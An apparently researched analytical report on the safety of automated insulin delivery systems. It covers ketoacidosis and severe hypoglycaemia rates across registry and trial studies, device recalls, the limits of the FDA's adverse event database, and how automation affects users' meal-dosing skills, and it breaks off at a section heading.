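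The wearer, who has no long-acting insulin in reserve, has to notice the problem and usually inject insulin with a pen or syringe. The task has passed to the wearer even though the pump is still in automated mode.

Some trial evidence supports this account. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that ketoacidosis in the trials was consistently attributed to infusion set failure or to people not using the device as intended. One trial in the review tested Control-IQ in 102 children aged 2 to 5. Adverse events affected 60% of the automated group and 32% of the control group, and most of the excess was high glucose caused by infusion set problems. However, some children in the control group used injections, so they could not have had infusion set problems.

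*Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis*, a 2026 study of ten years of admissions to a Norwegian university hospital, lists 276 ketoacidosis admissions of people already diagnosed with type 1 diabetes. Of these, 83 were pump users, and pump failure was the presumed cause in 24 (29%). Only six of the 83 used automated delivery, which is too few to show whether automation changes that share. Pump failure accounted for three of the six. Across all treatments, the most common cause was forgotten or deliberately omitted insulin, at 33%.

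The lack of long-acting insulin cannot by itself explain the DPV result, since both groups wore pumps. If automation did cause the extra cases, it must have made failures more frequent, harder to notice or quicker to become dangerous. For example, when a cannula is partly blocked, the algorithm can raise the dose and keep glucose near normal until the blockage is complete, which removes an early warning. People may also wait longer to act on high glucose because the algorithm usually brings it down. And if the algorithm had cut delivery shortly before the failure, less insulin would be left under the skin. Registry records cannot distinguish between these explanations.

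### Young people with high HbA1c

Among young people with an HbA1c of 8.5% or more, closed-loop use was associated with 3.72 more cases of ketoacidosis per 100 patient-years, or one extra case for every 27 years of use. This subgroup may account for most of the overall excess. The rate ratio for everyone else would be about 1.5 if the subgroup contributed 10% of the follow-up in each group, and close to 1, or almost no difference, if it contributed 20%.

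People with a high HbA1c often miss meal doses or go long periods without anyone checking their readings. These habits make them less likely to notice a failed infusion set within a few hours. High glucose is also less of a warning to someone who has it most days. The extra risk would therefore fall on the people least prepared to take over from the automation.

These people also gain the most from automation on average, so withholding it from them is a poor solution. In an Australian trial described in the 2026 paediatric review, people aged 12 to 25 who started with an HbA1c above 8.5% had an HbA1c 0.77 percentage points lower after six months with automation than with usual treatment. Karges and colleagues call for more education rather than withholding automation. The German Center for Diabetes Research's press release on the study, *Type 1 Diabetes* (2025), also advises monitoring ketones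 closely when glucose control may be failing.

The threefold ratio may exaggerate the effect of automation if the subgroup was defined by HbA1c measured during treatment. Automation lowers HbA1c in most people, so someone who is still above 8.5% while using it may rarely have automated mode on, or may miss most meal doses, and would be at high risk on any treatment. An open-loop user with the same HbA1c could be a more typical patient. Defining the subgroup by HbA1c measured before treatment would avoid this problem.

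### Pooled trials

Randomised trials avoid this kind of selection, but they have recorded very few cases. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) pooled 11 trials with 901 participants. Six of those trials, with 519 participants, reported eight cases of ketoacidosis in total, seven in people assigned to automation. The pooled rate ratio was 2.24 (confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42).

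That interval is too narrow for eight cases, seven of them in the automated groups. A standard calculation that allows for the larger size of those groups gives a range of about 0.6 to 40. Across all 11 trials, 58% of participants were assigned to automation, so if automation had no effect, at least seven of eight cases would still occur in the automated groups about 9% of the time. The result points in the same direction as the DPV study but adds little evidence.

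The same paper's summary says that automation improved glucose "without increasing adverse events", which is hard to reconcile with its ketoacidosis result. Similarly, the 2026 review says that emergencies were not consistently concentrated in the automated groups, but all five ketoacidosis cases that it assigns to a group occurred with automation. It would have been fairer for both papers to say that there were too few cases to tell. For severe hypoglycaemia, Steiman de Visser and colleagues found a risk ratio of 1.70 across four trials, with an interval from 0.63 to 4.60, which is compatible with a substantial benefit or a substantial harm.

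Some control groups in these trials used injections, so the trials partly compared pumps with injections. It is doubtful whether pumps alone raise the risk of ketoacidosis. *Severe Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children with Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2025 review, cites a DPV study in which severe ketoacidosis was less common in pump users than in people on injections, and a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in ketoacidosis between automated and conventional treatment.

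### The Control-IQ study and its historical comparison

*Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* (Graham, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), an American study, reached the opposite conclusion from the DPV study. It followed 3,157 people aged 6 and over who had started using Tandem's system. The FDA had approved the study as part of its surveillance of devices already on sale. Tandem employees worked on it with researchers at the University of California San Diego, who analysed the data. Participants filled in monthly surveys for a year, and staff checked reported emergencies by contacting participants and examining pump data.

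Ketoacidosis occurred at a rate of 1.93 per 100 patient-years in participants aged 6 to 17, compared with a historical rate of 12.81, and at 1.46 in adults, compared with 9.81. Severe hypoglycaemia was also less frequent than in the historical data, at 9.31 compared with 19.31 in the younger group and 9.77 compared with 29.49 in adults.

The historical rates came from a 2016–2018 survey by T1D Exchange, an American diabetes research organisation. The survey asked people whether they had had an emergency in the previous three months, and the new study multiplied the answers by four to get annual rates. People often report older events as recent, and multiplying by four would enlarge that error.

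The difference in how reports were checked matters even more. Graham and colleagues followed up survey reports of emergencies and discarded 1,194 because the events did not meet the study's definitions or lacked supporting evidence. Judging by the published rates, about 340 events remained. The historical rates rest on what people reported, without this checking. The difference in definitions would narrow the gap, because the historical survey counted ketoacidosis only if it led to an overnight hospital stay, and severe hypoglycaemia only if it caused a seizure or loss of consciousness. With such different methods, the sixfold gap is weak evidence about the effect of automation.

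The study's own rates are more useful than its comparison. Its ketoacidosis rate for young people, 1.93, is close to the 1.74 that the DPV study found with a closed loop, though it is based on only about 18 cases and the match is partly luck. The two studies differ mainly in their estimates of how much ketoacidosis people would have had without automation. The DPV estimate is stronger because its open-loop group came from the same clinics in the same years.

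### Who gets automated delivery

Several other studies link automation to fewer emergencies, but most are vulnerable to confounding: people who get the device differ from those who don't in ways that affect their risk. T1D Exchange's *Improve AID Use at T1D Diagnosis (IMPROVAID)* (2025) groups American children and adolescents by how soon after diagnosis they started automated delivery. Ketoacidosis occurred at a rate of 2.3 per 100 patient-years in those who started within six months, 2.9 in those who started at six to 12 months, 4.7 in those who started later, and 7.1 in those who had not started within two years. (The organisation's conference summary, published by T1D Exchange, attaches the 7.1 to late starters, but the slides give it to non-users.)

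The late starters show how much of this gradient comes from selection. The rates cover the two years after diagnosis, and this group spent at least the first of those years without the device. If they started at 18 months on average, three-quarters of their follow-up came before automation. Had they otherwise been like the non-users, and had automation then prevented every case, their rate would have been:

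7.1 × 0.75 ≈ 5.3 per 100 patient-years

The actual rate was 4.7, so these children were probably at lower risk before they got the device. The groups also differed in race and ethnicity. Of those who started within six months, 65% were non-Hispanic white and 5% non-Hispanic Black, compared with 42% and 16% of non-users.

In *Automated Insulin Delivery Is Associated with Reduced Hospital Admissions and Costs*, Burnside, Ellis and colleagues (2025) studied admissions for ketoacidosis or low glucose among children in Western Australia between January 2022 and April 2024. They adjusted their comparison of treatments for age, duration of diabetes and socioeconomic status, but not for HbA1c, which the DPV subgroup suggests is closely tied to the risk. In the limbic's *Real-world data back T1D tech subsidies for young adults*, specialist Jane Holmes-Walker also described less ketoacidosis among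 young Australian adults using diabetes technology.

*A nationwide 12 month observatory of automated insulin delivery* compares the same people before and after they started automation. The share who had ketoacidosis fell from 1.2% before automation to 0.6% in the year after, and the share who had severe hypoglycaemia fell from 4.1% to 0.9%. Some of the drop may be regression to the mean, since a bad year may prompt someone to seek a new treatment. These people had also lived with diabetes for about 19 years and started with an average HbA1c of 7.6%, so they may have been better at spotting a failed infusion set than the teenagers in the DPV study.

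Sweden's national register has so far provided evidence on glucose but not on emergencies. In Ståhl, Hellman and Ekelund's *Automated Insulin Delivery Associated with Superior Glycemic Outcomes in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026), HbA1c in adults was up to 5 mmol/mol (about half a percentage point) lower with automation.

| Source | Comparison group | Ketoacidosis with automation | Ketoacidosis without |
|---|---|---|---|
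| Karges and colleagues | Open-loop pump users, same clinics and years | 1.74 per 100 patient-years | 0.96 |
| Steiman de Visser and colleagues | Randomised controls, some on injections | 7 cases | 1 case |
| Graham and colleagues, ages 6 to 17 | Survey from 2016 to 2018 | 1.93 per 100 patient-years | 12.81 |
| Graham and colleagues, adults | Survey from 2016 to 2018 | 1.46 per 100 patient-years | 9.81 |
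| T1D Exchange | Children who had not started within two years | 2.3 per 100 patient-years (started within six months) | 7.1 |
| *A nationwide 12 month observatory of automated insulin delivery* | The same people a year earlier | 0.6% of people | 1.2% |

Among studies that report rates per 100 patient-years, the rates with automation all lie between 1.5 and 2.3, while the rates without it vary more than tenfold. Much of the disagreement between studies therefore comes from the choice of comparison group.

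Karges and colleagues adjusted for confounding by weighting. They estimated each person's probability of receiving a closed loop from characteristics recorded at the start, then gave more weight to people whose treatment was unlikely given those characteristics. For example, a closed-loop user with an estimated probability of 20% would count as five people, and one with a probability of 80% as 1.25. Weighting makes the two groups similar on the characteristics used in the estimate, but it cannot balance what the registry doesn't record, such as how often a family checks the pump overnight.

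A standard formula shows how strong such a hidden factor would need to be to explain the whole result:

1.81 + √(1.81 × 0.81) ≈ 3.0

To explain the whole 81% excess in ketoacidosis, an unmeasured confounder would have to be about three times as common among closed-loop users as among open-loop users, and also triple the risk of ketoacidosis. To bring the lower end of the confidence interval down to no excess, both ratios would have to be about 2.1. Doctors may have steered some of their highest-risk patients towards automation, but a threefold imbalance remaining after the weighting seems unlikely. Confounding probably accounts for part of the excess and is less likely to account for all of it.

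### Automated or manual mode at the start of an emergency

All of these rates combine emergencies that began in automated mode with those that began in manual mode. In the DPV study, follow-up of the closed-loop group includes the hours when automation was off. The extra ketoacidosis therefore cannot be attributed to exits from automated mode, or to automation while it was running.

A rough calculation suggests that exits alone are an unlikely cause. Suppose closed-loop users spent 5% of their time in manual mode, roughly what device uploads show, and had the open-loop rate of 0.96 the rest of the time. To produce the overall rate of 1.74, the rate in manual mode would have to be:

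(1.74 − 0.95 × 0.96) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 16.6 per 100 patient-years

That is 17 times the rate among people who always used manual mode. If young people in ordinary clinics spent 20% of their time in manual mode, the rate would still have to be about five times as high. An outdated preset basal rate could raise the risk, but probably not by that much, because the pump would still deliver some insulin.

Even a record of the pump's mode at diagnosis could mislead. On a 670G, a blocked cannula would push glucose above the threshold for leaving automated mode, and the pump would switch to manual mode hours before the person reached hospital. The log would show ketoacidosis in manual mode, although the failure began in automated mode and caused the switch. On a 780G, the same failure could lead to ketoacidosis with automation still on. A useful analysis would need to record when the infusion set failed,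 when glucose began to rise and when the pump left automated mode, if it did.

Graham and colleagues had much of this information. They used pump data to check the emergencies people reported, and their rates imply about 49 cases of ketoacidosis, enough for a first count by mode. They also cite the French trial of Control-IQ, in which 122 children had no ketoacidosis or severe hypoglycaemia while the system was active over 36 weeks. The trial covered only about 84 patient-years, so by the rule of three the true rate of either emergency could be as high as 3.6 per 100 patient-years, double the closed-loop rate of ketoacidosis in the DPV study.

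## Incident reports: harm that began when automation stopped

Registry rates combine emergencies from automated and manual mode, so evidence on the moment of handback has to come from individual events in which investigators knew what the pump was doing. Trials by the Cambridge group behind CamAPS FX provide six cases of severe hypoglycaemia in five people. The algorithm was off in all six, but only two are known to have happened within about an hour after it stopped.

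### Two severe lows after a lost wireless link

*Home use of closed-loop insulin delivery for overnight glucose control in adults* (Thabit, Lubina-Solomon and colleagues, 2014) reports the two cases. In the trial, 24 adults used automated insulin delivery at home overnight for four weeks without supervision. The algorithm ran on a handheld computer connected by cable to the sensor's receiver, and it sent the pump a new insulin rate wirelessly every 12 minutes. If the wireless link failed, the algorithm could no longer control the pump, but the sensor kept working.

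Automation stopped unintentionally 112 times, or about once every five nights of use, and 68 of those stops came from a lost link to the pump. The system was designed to respond by sounding an alarm and returning to the person's usual insulin rate within 30 to 60 minutes.

Both people who had a severe low had a history of not feeling low glucose coming on. The order of events was the same in each case:

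1. The algorithm forecast a low and suspended insulin.
2. The wireless link to the pump failed while insulin was still suspended.
3. The pump started delivering again, at the standard rate for one person and at half of it for the other.
4. About an hour after the link failed, the person had a severe low.

The insulin that caused the low was probably in the body before the link failed, because the pump had probably delivered too little after it restarted. On nights without automation, participants received a median of 4.9 units between midnight and 7 a.m., or 0.7 units an hour. If the pump restarted half an hour after the link failed, it had delivered about 0.35 units by the time of the low. In someone whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit, that would eventually lower glucose by 14 mg/dL, and most of that drop would have come after the low.

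The investigators' explanations fit that reading. One person had been more physically active than usual that day. The other had accidentally taken too much insulin. According to the 2014 report, this happened while the person was changing the pump's rate to set up automation for the night. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, a later pooled analysis by Thabit, Elleri and colleagues (2015), instead places the mistake during a change of infusion set. If the 2014 report is right, the problem began while the person was handing control to the automation, a few hours before control returned to the person.

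So the algorithm was already withholding insulin, which was all it could do about an approaching low. That was probably not going to be enough, and someone had to wake up and eat. The sensor was still working, so its low-glucose alarm, initially set at 63 mg/dL, should have been able to sound, as should the alarm for the lost link. Neither paper mentions whether an alarm woke anyone during the two events.

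Thabit and colleagues concluded that the lows were unrelated to the algorithm's instructions. That is correct but narrow, because users also depend on the system's wireless link and fallback state. Nobody had a severe low in the comparison period, when the same people used a pump and sensor without automation. If automation made no difference, both events would still occur in the automated period one time in four, so the trial cannot settle whether the system raised the risk. Ordinary lows became rarer with automation. In the pooled analysis, which added 16 adolescents, the median time below 70 mg/dL overnight was 1.9% with automation and 2.9% without.

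Two severe lows in 112 interruptions is a rate of one in 56, with a 95% interval from roughly one in 460 to one in 16. At that rate, the roughly 2,400 exits in the 780G pivotal trial would have produced about 43 severe lows, but there were none. This is partly because the 780G trial excluded people who could not feel lows. The 2014 device was also a prototype with an unreliable link, and most 780G exits had causes unrelated to a forecast low, such as an expired sensor.

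The Cambridge group's later protocol for a six-month trial in children and adolescents, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, has a safeguard against this sequence. The pump still returns to its programmed rate within 30 minutes of losing the algorithm, but it also has its own low-glucose suspend, initially set at 70 mg/dL. The suspend works without the algorithm as long as sensor readings reach the pump, so it doesn't protect against sensor failure.

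### Severe lows when the system was switched off or had been off for a day

The other four cases are less informative about handback. *Home Use of an Artificial Beta Cell in Type 1 Diabetes* (2015) reports two trials in which people used automation for 12 weeks, 33 adults day and night and 25 children and adolescents only overnight. Its abstract lists three severe lows during the automated phase, all when the system was not in use. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that one adult had a severe low after a low battery interrupted automation, which makes it a true handback, and that one adolescent had the other two while the system was not turned on. The limbic describes those two as seizures. Since the adolescents' system was off during the day by design, they probably reflect that person's general risk more than anything the device did.

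*Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* (Boughton, Tripyla and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 26 people with type 2 diabetes who were on dialysis and had an average age of 68. Each spent 20 days on a fully automated system, which needed no meal doses, and 20 days on their usual insulin. Their glucose was in the trial's target range of 100 to 180 mg/dL 53% of the time with automation and 38% without it.

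One person had a severe low during the automated period, more than 24 hours after the algorithm last ran. Kidney failure alters how the body handles insulin, but a fast-acting dose from the algorithm is an unlikely cause a day later. The low should be attributed to whatever treatment replaced the automation, which may have been the pump's programmed rate or the person's own injections.

These participants were also in a poor position to take over. The study team managed the devices, changed infusion sets at dialysis sessions, and made 11 extra visits to replace infusion sets, sensors or batteries. This kept the training burden low, but Boughton and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves open whether such patients could run the system themselves. An interruption between visits could also last until somebody came.

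### Faults that made many users take over

Trials involve dozens of people with a telephone helpline. When a product on general sale has a fault, thousands of people may have to take over with no more help than an email. In the United States, such faults usually become public through recalls, which include software corrections as well as product removals. The FDA put all six recalls below in its most serious class, for products that may cause serious injury or death.

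| Start | Product | Fault | Reported injuries | Main instructions to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Tandem's iPhone app, version 2.7 | Drained the pump's battery, which could shut it down | 224 | Update the app, charge the pump before sleep, carry backup supplies |
| February 2025 | Tandem pumps with Control-IQ+ software 7.9 | Misread glucose trends around gaps in sensor data | None listed | Turn off Control-IQ+ at once and use programmed settings |
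| July 2025 | Tandem t:slim X2 | Speaker wiring fault that stops all insulin | 59 | Keep using the pump, turn on phone alerts, have a backup |
| October 2025 | Tandem Mobi | False motor fault that stops all insulin | 4 | Update the software, have a backup |
| March 2026 | Omnipod 5 | Tear inside the pod that leaks insulin | 476 | Stop using affected pods |
| May 2026 | Omnipod 5 and two older Omnipods | Tear in the cannula just above the skin | 24 | Stop using affected pods |

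According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, the 2024 fault occurred when the phone app repeatedly crashed and restarted, creating so much Bluetooth traffic that the pump's battery ran down early. A pump that shuts down delivers no insulin, so the user loses the basal supply along with the automation. Sherr and colleagues had warned in 2022 that phone updates and flat phone batteries could disrupt insulin delivery once phones controlled the pump, but in this case the phone kept running and drained the pump's battery. The recall covered 85,863 devices, and the first correction did not fully work. Tandem told users in August that batteries might still be draining after the update, and released another version later that month.

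Two of the 2025 faults involved parts that warn the user. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice on the t:slim X2, a wiring problem in the speaker triggers an error, "Malfunction 16", which stops insulin delivery and cuts off sensor readings. Tandem advised users to turn on notifications in its phone app and to use the sensor maker's app as a second source of glucose alarms, and promised an update with persistent vibration alerts. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice on the smaller Mobi pump, its software checks the electric current through the vibration motor and could falsely detect a motor failure. The pump then stopped insulin delivery and disconnected from both the sensor and the phone app.

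A pump that cannot alert its wearer is dangerous, which is a reason to shut it down, but a shutdown stops all insulin delivery. In the Mobi, the alarm fault that triggered the shutdown did not exist. In most cases it would probably be safer for the pump to continue at the programmed basal rate while the phone raised the alarm, as long as the two stayed connected.

In February 2025, Tandem deliberately handed control back to users because of a software error. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes an error in how the new software filled gaps in sensor data when glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. The algorithm could then give too much or too little insulin. Tandem phoned each affected customer the next day, asked them to switch the algorithm off, and followed up by email in March. The record covers only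 85 Mobi pumps, and a companion FDA record describes the same defect. This is by far the best way to lose automation. The users were awake, knew why it was happening, and still received basal insulin from their pumps. The four-week suspension in the Control-IQ trial was the same kind of handback, and no emergencies followed it.

In the two Omnipod recalls, by contrast, the automation could keep running while insulin leaked, as it can after an infusion set failure. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice on the March fault says that the leak may cause no alarm and that users should not rely on alarms to tell them something is wrong. If enough insulin reaches the electronics to cause a short circuit, the pod sounds a hazard alarm and stops. Otherwise the most likely warning is the alert for long periods at maximum delivery. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026) notes that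 this alert responds to persistent high glucose and does not detect the leak. By the time it sounds, the user has been short of insulin for hours.

The May fault was easier to find because the leak was outside the pod and could leave wet skin or a smell of insulin, but the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice on those pods warns that users may miss it. Both notices told people who ran out of unaffected pods to ask their clinician about other ways of taking insulin. Someone with no long-acting insulin at home would have to arrange that quickly.

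None of the notices on the five faults with injury counts reports a death.

### What the US adverse event database can show

The counts above come from reports like those in MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's public database of medical device problems. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions when they learn of them, and hospitals have narrower reporting duties. Patients and clinicians can report voluntarily.

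MAUDE is useful for finding out that a failure can happen. A torn tube inside a pod may be too rare to appear in a trial of 150 people, but a few dozen similar reports can lead a manufacturer to a faulty production line. The narratives sometimes also give the order of events, which no registry records.

Injury rates are hard to calculate because the database doesn't record how much people used the devices. For example, the March 2026 recall covered 1,240,115 pods, with 476 reported injuries. If customers had worn every pod for the full three days, that would be about 10,200 person-years and 4.7 reported injuries per 100 person-years. If they had worn only half of the pods before the recall, the rate would be 9.3. The tear also may not have caused every injury. At the closed-loop rate of ketoacidosis in the German-led registry study, 10,200 person-years would produce around 180 cases with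 no defect. Other injuries went unreported, because some people with a leaking pod went to hospital and never suspected the pod, or never told Insulet.

Publicity also affects the number of reported injuries. When Tandem wrote to customers about its app on 26 March 2024, it knew of one injury that had needed medical treatment, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall after glitches drained insulin*. By 15 April, 224 injuries had been reported. Few of the additional 223 can have happened in those three weeks. More likely, customers who had blamed an old battery for an earlier injury read the letter and contacted the company, though the two figures may also use different definitions of injury.

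The count for the speaker fault also depends on the definition used. The University of Washington's *Tandem insulin pump error prompts urgent correction* lists 700 adverse events, 59 of which were injuries. Ranking manufacturers by number of reports would give different results depending on which figure was used, and would make a company look worse for making complaints easy.

The patient, the hospital and the manufacturer may each report the same event, and matching their reports is hard because the public version omits identifying details. Many reports contain little more than a phone call, with no pump log and no device to examine, as people throw used pods away. The report form also has no standard field for automated or manual mode, which is the worst gap for studying handbacks. The mode is recorded only if the narrative mentions it, and the narrative often comes from someone who woke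 up in hospital. A search for ketoacidosis on AID systems therefore cannot show how many cases began after the system left automated mode, and a report on its own cannot prove that the device caused the harm.

### Why some handbacks are more dangerous than others

The danger of handing control back depends heavily on what the automation was compensating for when it stopped. In the 2014 trial, the algorithm was preventing low blood glucose, and an emergency developed within an hour. If the person is instead left short of insulin, they have more time to act, though much less if the pump stops altogether, as in the Tandem faults.

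How much of that interval a person can use depends on the time of day. At 3 p.m., someone who hears that the link has failed can look at the sensor, see a falling reading and drink some juice. At 3 a.m., the same person may sleep through the alarm, and someone who cannot feel lows has no second warning. Carlson and colleagues found that night-time exits from automation are routine even on the 780G.

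The content of a warning also matters. An alarm for a lost connection prompts the user to fix the connection. In the two cases from 2014, users urgently needed to know that the algorithm had stopped insulin because it predicted low glucose, and the right response was to check glucose and eat. The handheld computer had that information when the link failed. A pump could report it whenever automation stops, along with the last forecast and the amount of insulin still active, so that a person woken at night would know whether to take sugar or replace the infusion set.

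## Dosing records and interviews: what happens to self-management skill

An alarm at 3 a.m. helps only if the person knows what to do next, and people on automated insulin delivery may go months without using that knowledge. Managing diabetes by hand takes several skills, some of which they practise far more than others.

| Skill | Practice while automation runs | Need at a handback |
|---|---|---|
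| Estimating carbohydrate | Most meals, though some systems accept a rough meal size | Every meal, and the algorithm no longer corrects a wrong estimate |
| Dosing before meals | Most meals | Every meal, and nothing covers for a forgotten dose |
| Adjusting settings | Now and then, often with a clinic | As soon as an outdated basal rate takes effect |
| Spotting pump failure | Only when an infusion set, pod or pump fails | Within hours, sometimes with the pump still in automated mode |
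| Switching to injections | Hardly ever | When the pump stops and there is no replacement at hand |

Users therefore get the least practice at the tasks that matter most in an emergency. Scheiner (2024), in *A.I.D. = New Opportunities*, an article for diabetes educators, estimates that people who neglect the tasks automation leaves to them will spend at most about half the day in the target range. Most research on skill concerns meals, because pumps log every dose and carbohydrate entry.

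### Four years of meal records

The longest record covers four years and comes from 48 young people in Britain who used a hybrid closed loop from soon after diagnosis (Royston, Ware and colleagues, 2026, *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes*). They were 12 on average at the start and used the Cambridge algorithm that now runs in CamAPS FX. The researchers counted a bolus as a meal dose if the user gave it within five minutes of entering carbohydrate.

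| | Months 0–3 | Months 9–12 | Months 21–24 | Months 42–48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough data | 29 | 35 | 41 | 37 |
| Meal doses per day | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Carbohydrate entered per day | 236 g | 214 g | 196 g | 184 g |
| Meal insulin per day | 15.1 units | 18.5 units | 23.4 units | 22.0 units |
| Meal insulin as a share of all insulin | 58% | 43% | 40% | 34% |
| Insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate | 0.6 units | 0.9 units | 1.0 units | 1.3 units |
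| Glucose rise after a meal dose | 49 mg/dL | 55 mg/dL | 57 mg/dL | 59 mg/dL |
| Time in range | 81% | 75% | 72% | 65% |

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much insulin the algorithm gave, after subtracting meal doses and a small amount of other manual insulin:

Months 0–3: 15.1 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 26 units a day in total, about 11 of them from the algorithm

Months 42–48: 22.0 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 65 units a day in total, about 39 of them from the algorithm

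The study classes all insulin the algorithm delivers as basal, including any extra it gives to lower glucose after a missed or undersized meal dose. Royston and colleagues conclude that the algorithm was partly making up for missed doses, and for meal settings or carbohydrate estimates that were too low. It did not make up for them fully, since the rise in glucose after meals grew over the years, even with meals for which the user gave no dose left out of the measurement.

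### Loss of skill or something else

Most of the change in insulin shares came too early for deskilling to explain it, although fewer doses, less carbohydrate entered and worse glucose would fit deskilling. The meal share fell by 24 percentage points, 15 of them in the first year, when the number of meal doses hardly changed. A possible cause is that newly diagnosed people often still make some insulin and need more from the pump as this fades. Time in range had already dropped from 81% to 70% by months 12 to 15, when participants gave the most meal doses, 5.9 a day.

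The meal share can also fall simply because an algorithm has started working. In *Control-IQ Technology Positively Impacts Patient Reported Outcome Measures and Glycemic Control*, a study of young people starting that system, the total daily dose stayed the same but the basal share rose from 38.8% to 43.3% within four weeks, which is too short a time for anyone to lose much skill.

The last two years are harder to explain away. Meal doses fell from 5.0 to 3.7 a day and time in range from 72% to 65%, so seven points is about the most that a decline in meal dosing could account for. A figure in *Nutrition therapy in the era of automated insulin delivery* (Talbo, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how much of that it did account for. On the 780G, time above 180 mg/dL was 15 to 20% higher, apparently in percentage points, when users did not announce meals of 40 g or more. If that excess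 lasted four hours for each of the 1.3 missing doses:

1.3 × 4 hours × 15 to 20% ≈ 47 to 62 minutes a day, or 3 to 4 points of time in range

Missing doses could then explain about half of the later fall, or less if many were for snacks. The estimate is also partly based on results from a different algorithm.

Adolescence is a strong alternative explanation for the missing doses. The participants aged from about 12 to about 16, and *Glycemic Control, Basal/Bolus Distribution, BMI and Meal Management in Children and Adolescents*, from an Italian clinic, describes missed and late doses as very common at that age. The British trial had a randomised control group on standard insulin treatment, but this analysis covers only the closed-loop group.

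A Swiss trial offers a rough substitute. In *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery*, Laesser, Piazza and colleagues (2024) studied 43 people with an average age of 16 who had had diabetes for about eight years. Three-quarters had been injecting insulin until they started CamAPS FX for the trial. While counting carbohydrate on that system, they gave 3.7 doses and entered 156 g of carbohydrate a day, took 35% of their insulin as boluses and spent 71% of the time in range. The British group's figures after four years were 3.7 doses, 184 g, 34% and 65%.

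Teenagers with a few months of automation dosed for meals about as often as teenagers with four years of it, which counts against a slow loss of skill. The similarity doesn't rule out a quick change in habits, because the Swiss participants were already using automation and may have started skipping doses as soon as an algorithm could compensate for missed ones.

Larger portions could also be involved. Carbohydrate entries fell by 22% over years in which most children eat more. Even if these teenagers ate no more than before, 52 g a day would be missing from the log, about as much as they entered for one meal. They may have skipped entries or kept entering the old amount for larger meals, and Royston and colleagues had no dietary records or weights to tell which. Talbo's group cites a review in which some users of automated systems reported bigger portions and more energy-dense food. In *Does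 minimed 780G™ insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake*, Atik-Altinok, Mansuroglu and colleagues (2024) found no significant change in the proportions of carbohydrate, protein and fat in the food diaries of 29 people over their first six months on the 780G. Those proportions can stay the same while portions grow.

Finally, some participants may have relied on the algorithm by choice. Talbo and colleagues also report that on the 780G an unannounced 20 g snack made no significant difference to glucose afterwards. A teenager who has noticed this loses little by not entering a biscuit. Dosing records can't distinguish that choice from inability, because they show only what people did.

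The British teenagers did more for themselves in one respect. The insulin they gave by hand without entering carbohydrates rose from 0.3 to 3.3 units a day, or from 2% to 13% of all the insulin they gave themselves. Some of it was probably to correct high glucose. Some may have been for meals they dosed by guesswork, in which case they dosed for food more often than the log shows.

### Whether precise counting still matters

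If a rough carbohydrate estimate works nearly as well as a precise one, users who stop counting carefully lose little while automation runs. Laesser and colleagues tested whether it does in a Swiss trial. Each participant spent three months entering grams of carbohydrate and three months tapping one of four meal-size icons, with the order of the two periods randomized. Staff set the medium icon to the person's average meal, taken from a three-day record. A snack counted as 25% of that amount, a small meal as 50% and a large meal as 150%.

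Time in range was 0.6 percentage points lower with the icons (95% confidence interval from 2.4 lower to 1.1 higher), well within the five-point margin the researchers had set as acceptable. The algorithm delivered 2.7 more units of insulin a day when participants used the icons, which helped compensate for the rougher entries.

Other comparisons, which Laesser and colleagues summarise, were less favourable:

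| System | People and design | Time in range, rough entry | Time in range, counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamAPS FX | 43 aged 12 to 20, crossover trial | 69.9% | 70.7% |
| MiniMed 780G | 34 adolescents, separate groups | 73.5% | 80.3% |
| Research system | 30 adults, three-week crossover trial | 70.5% | 74.1% |
| DBLG1 | 1,958 adults, days with each method, not randomised | 69.7% | 70.7% |

The 780G trial excluded anyone whose carbohydrate estimates were more than 20% out, so its counting group was unusually accurate. Participants with fixed meal sizes gave only 3.7 meal doses a day, compared with 5.1 in the counting group, so the gap of nearly seven points may be due as much to missed doses as to imprecise ones. The research system trial gave everyone the same meal categories, whereas the Swiss icons matched each person's usual meals.

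Studies of automated insulin delivery without meal entry are smaller. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a residential camp where 16 adolescents used an open-source system for three days each with exact, rough and no meal entry. Mean time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% with all three methods. In *The CRUMB study*, 20 young people ate breakfasts containing 30 g of carbohydrate, with and without announcing them. The change in glucose after four hours did not differ significantly. Three days at a camp and a 30 g breakfast are both easy tests for an algorithm.

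With automation on, precise carbohydrate counting seems to add between almost zero and seven percentage points to time in range. None of these trials examined how rough entry affects a person's dosing in manual mode, where no algorithm corrects the error.

The Swiss participants also estimated the carbohydrate in pictures of 16 dishes before the trial. They were wrong by 23 g on average and tended to guess 16 g too low. Most had no experience of automation, so they could not have lost the skill by relying on it. For someone who needs one unit per 10 g, a 16 g underestimate leaves the dose 1.6 units short. If one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, the person ends up about 65 mg/dL higher than intended. Overestimates are more dangerous, and *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy*, a guide for clinicians, warns that automation cannot make up for them either.

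### Settings and the switch to injections

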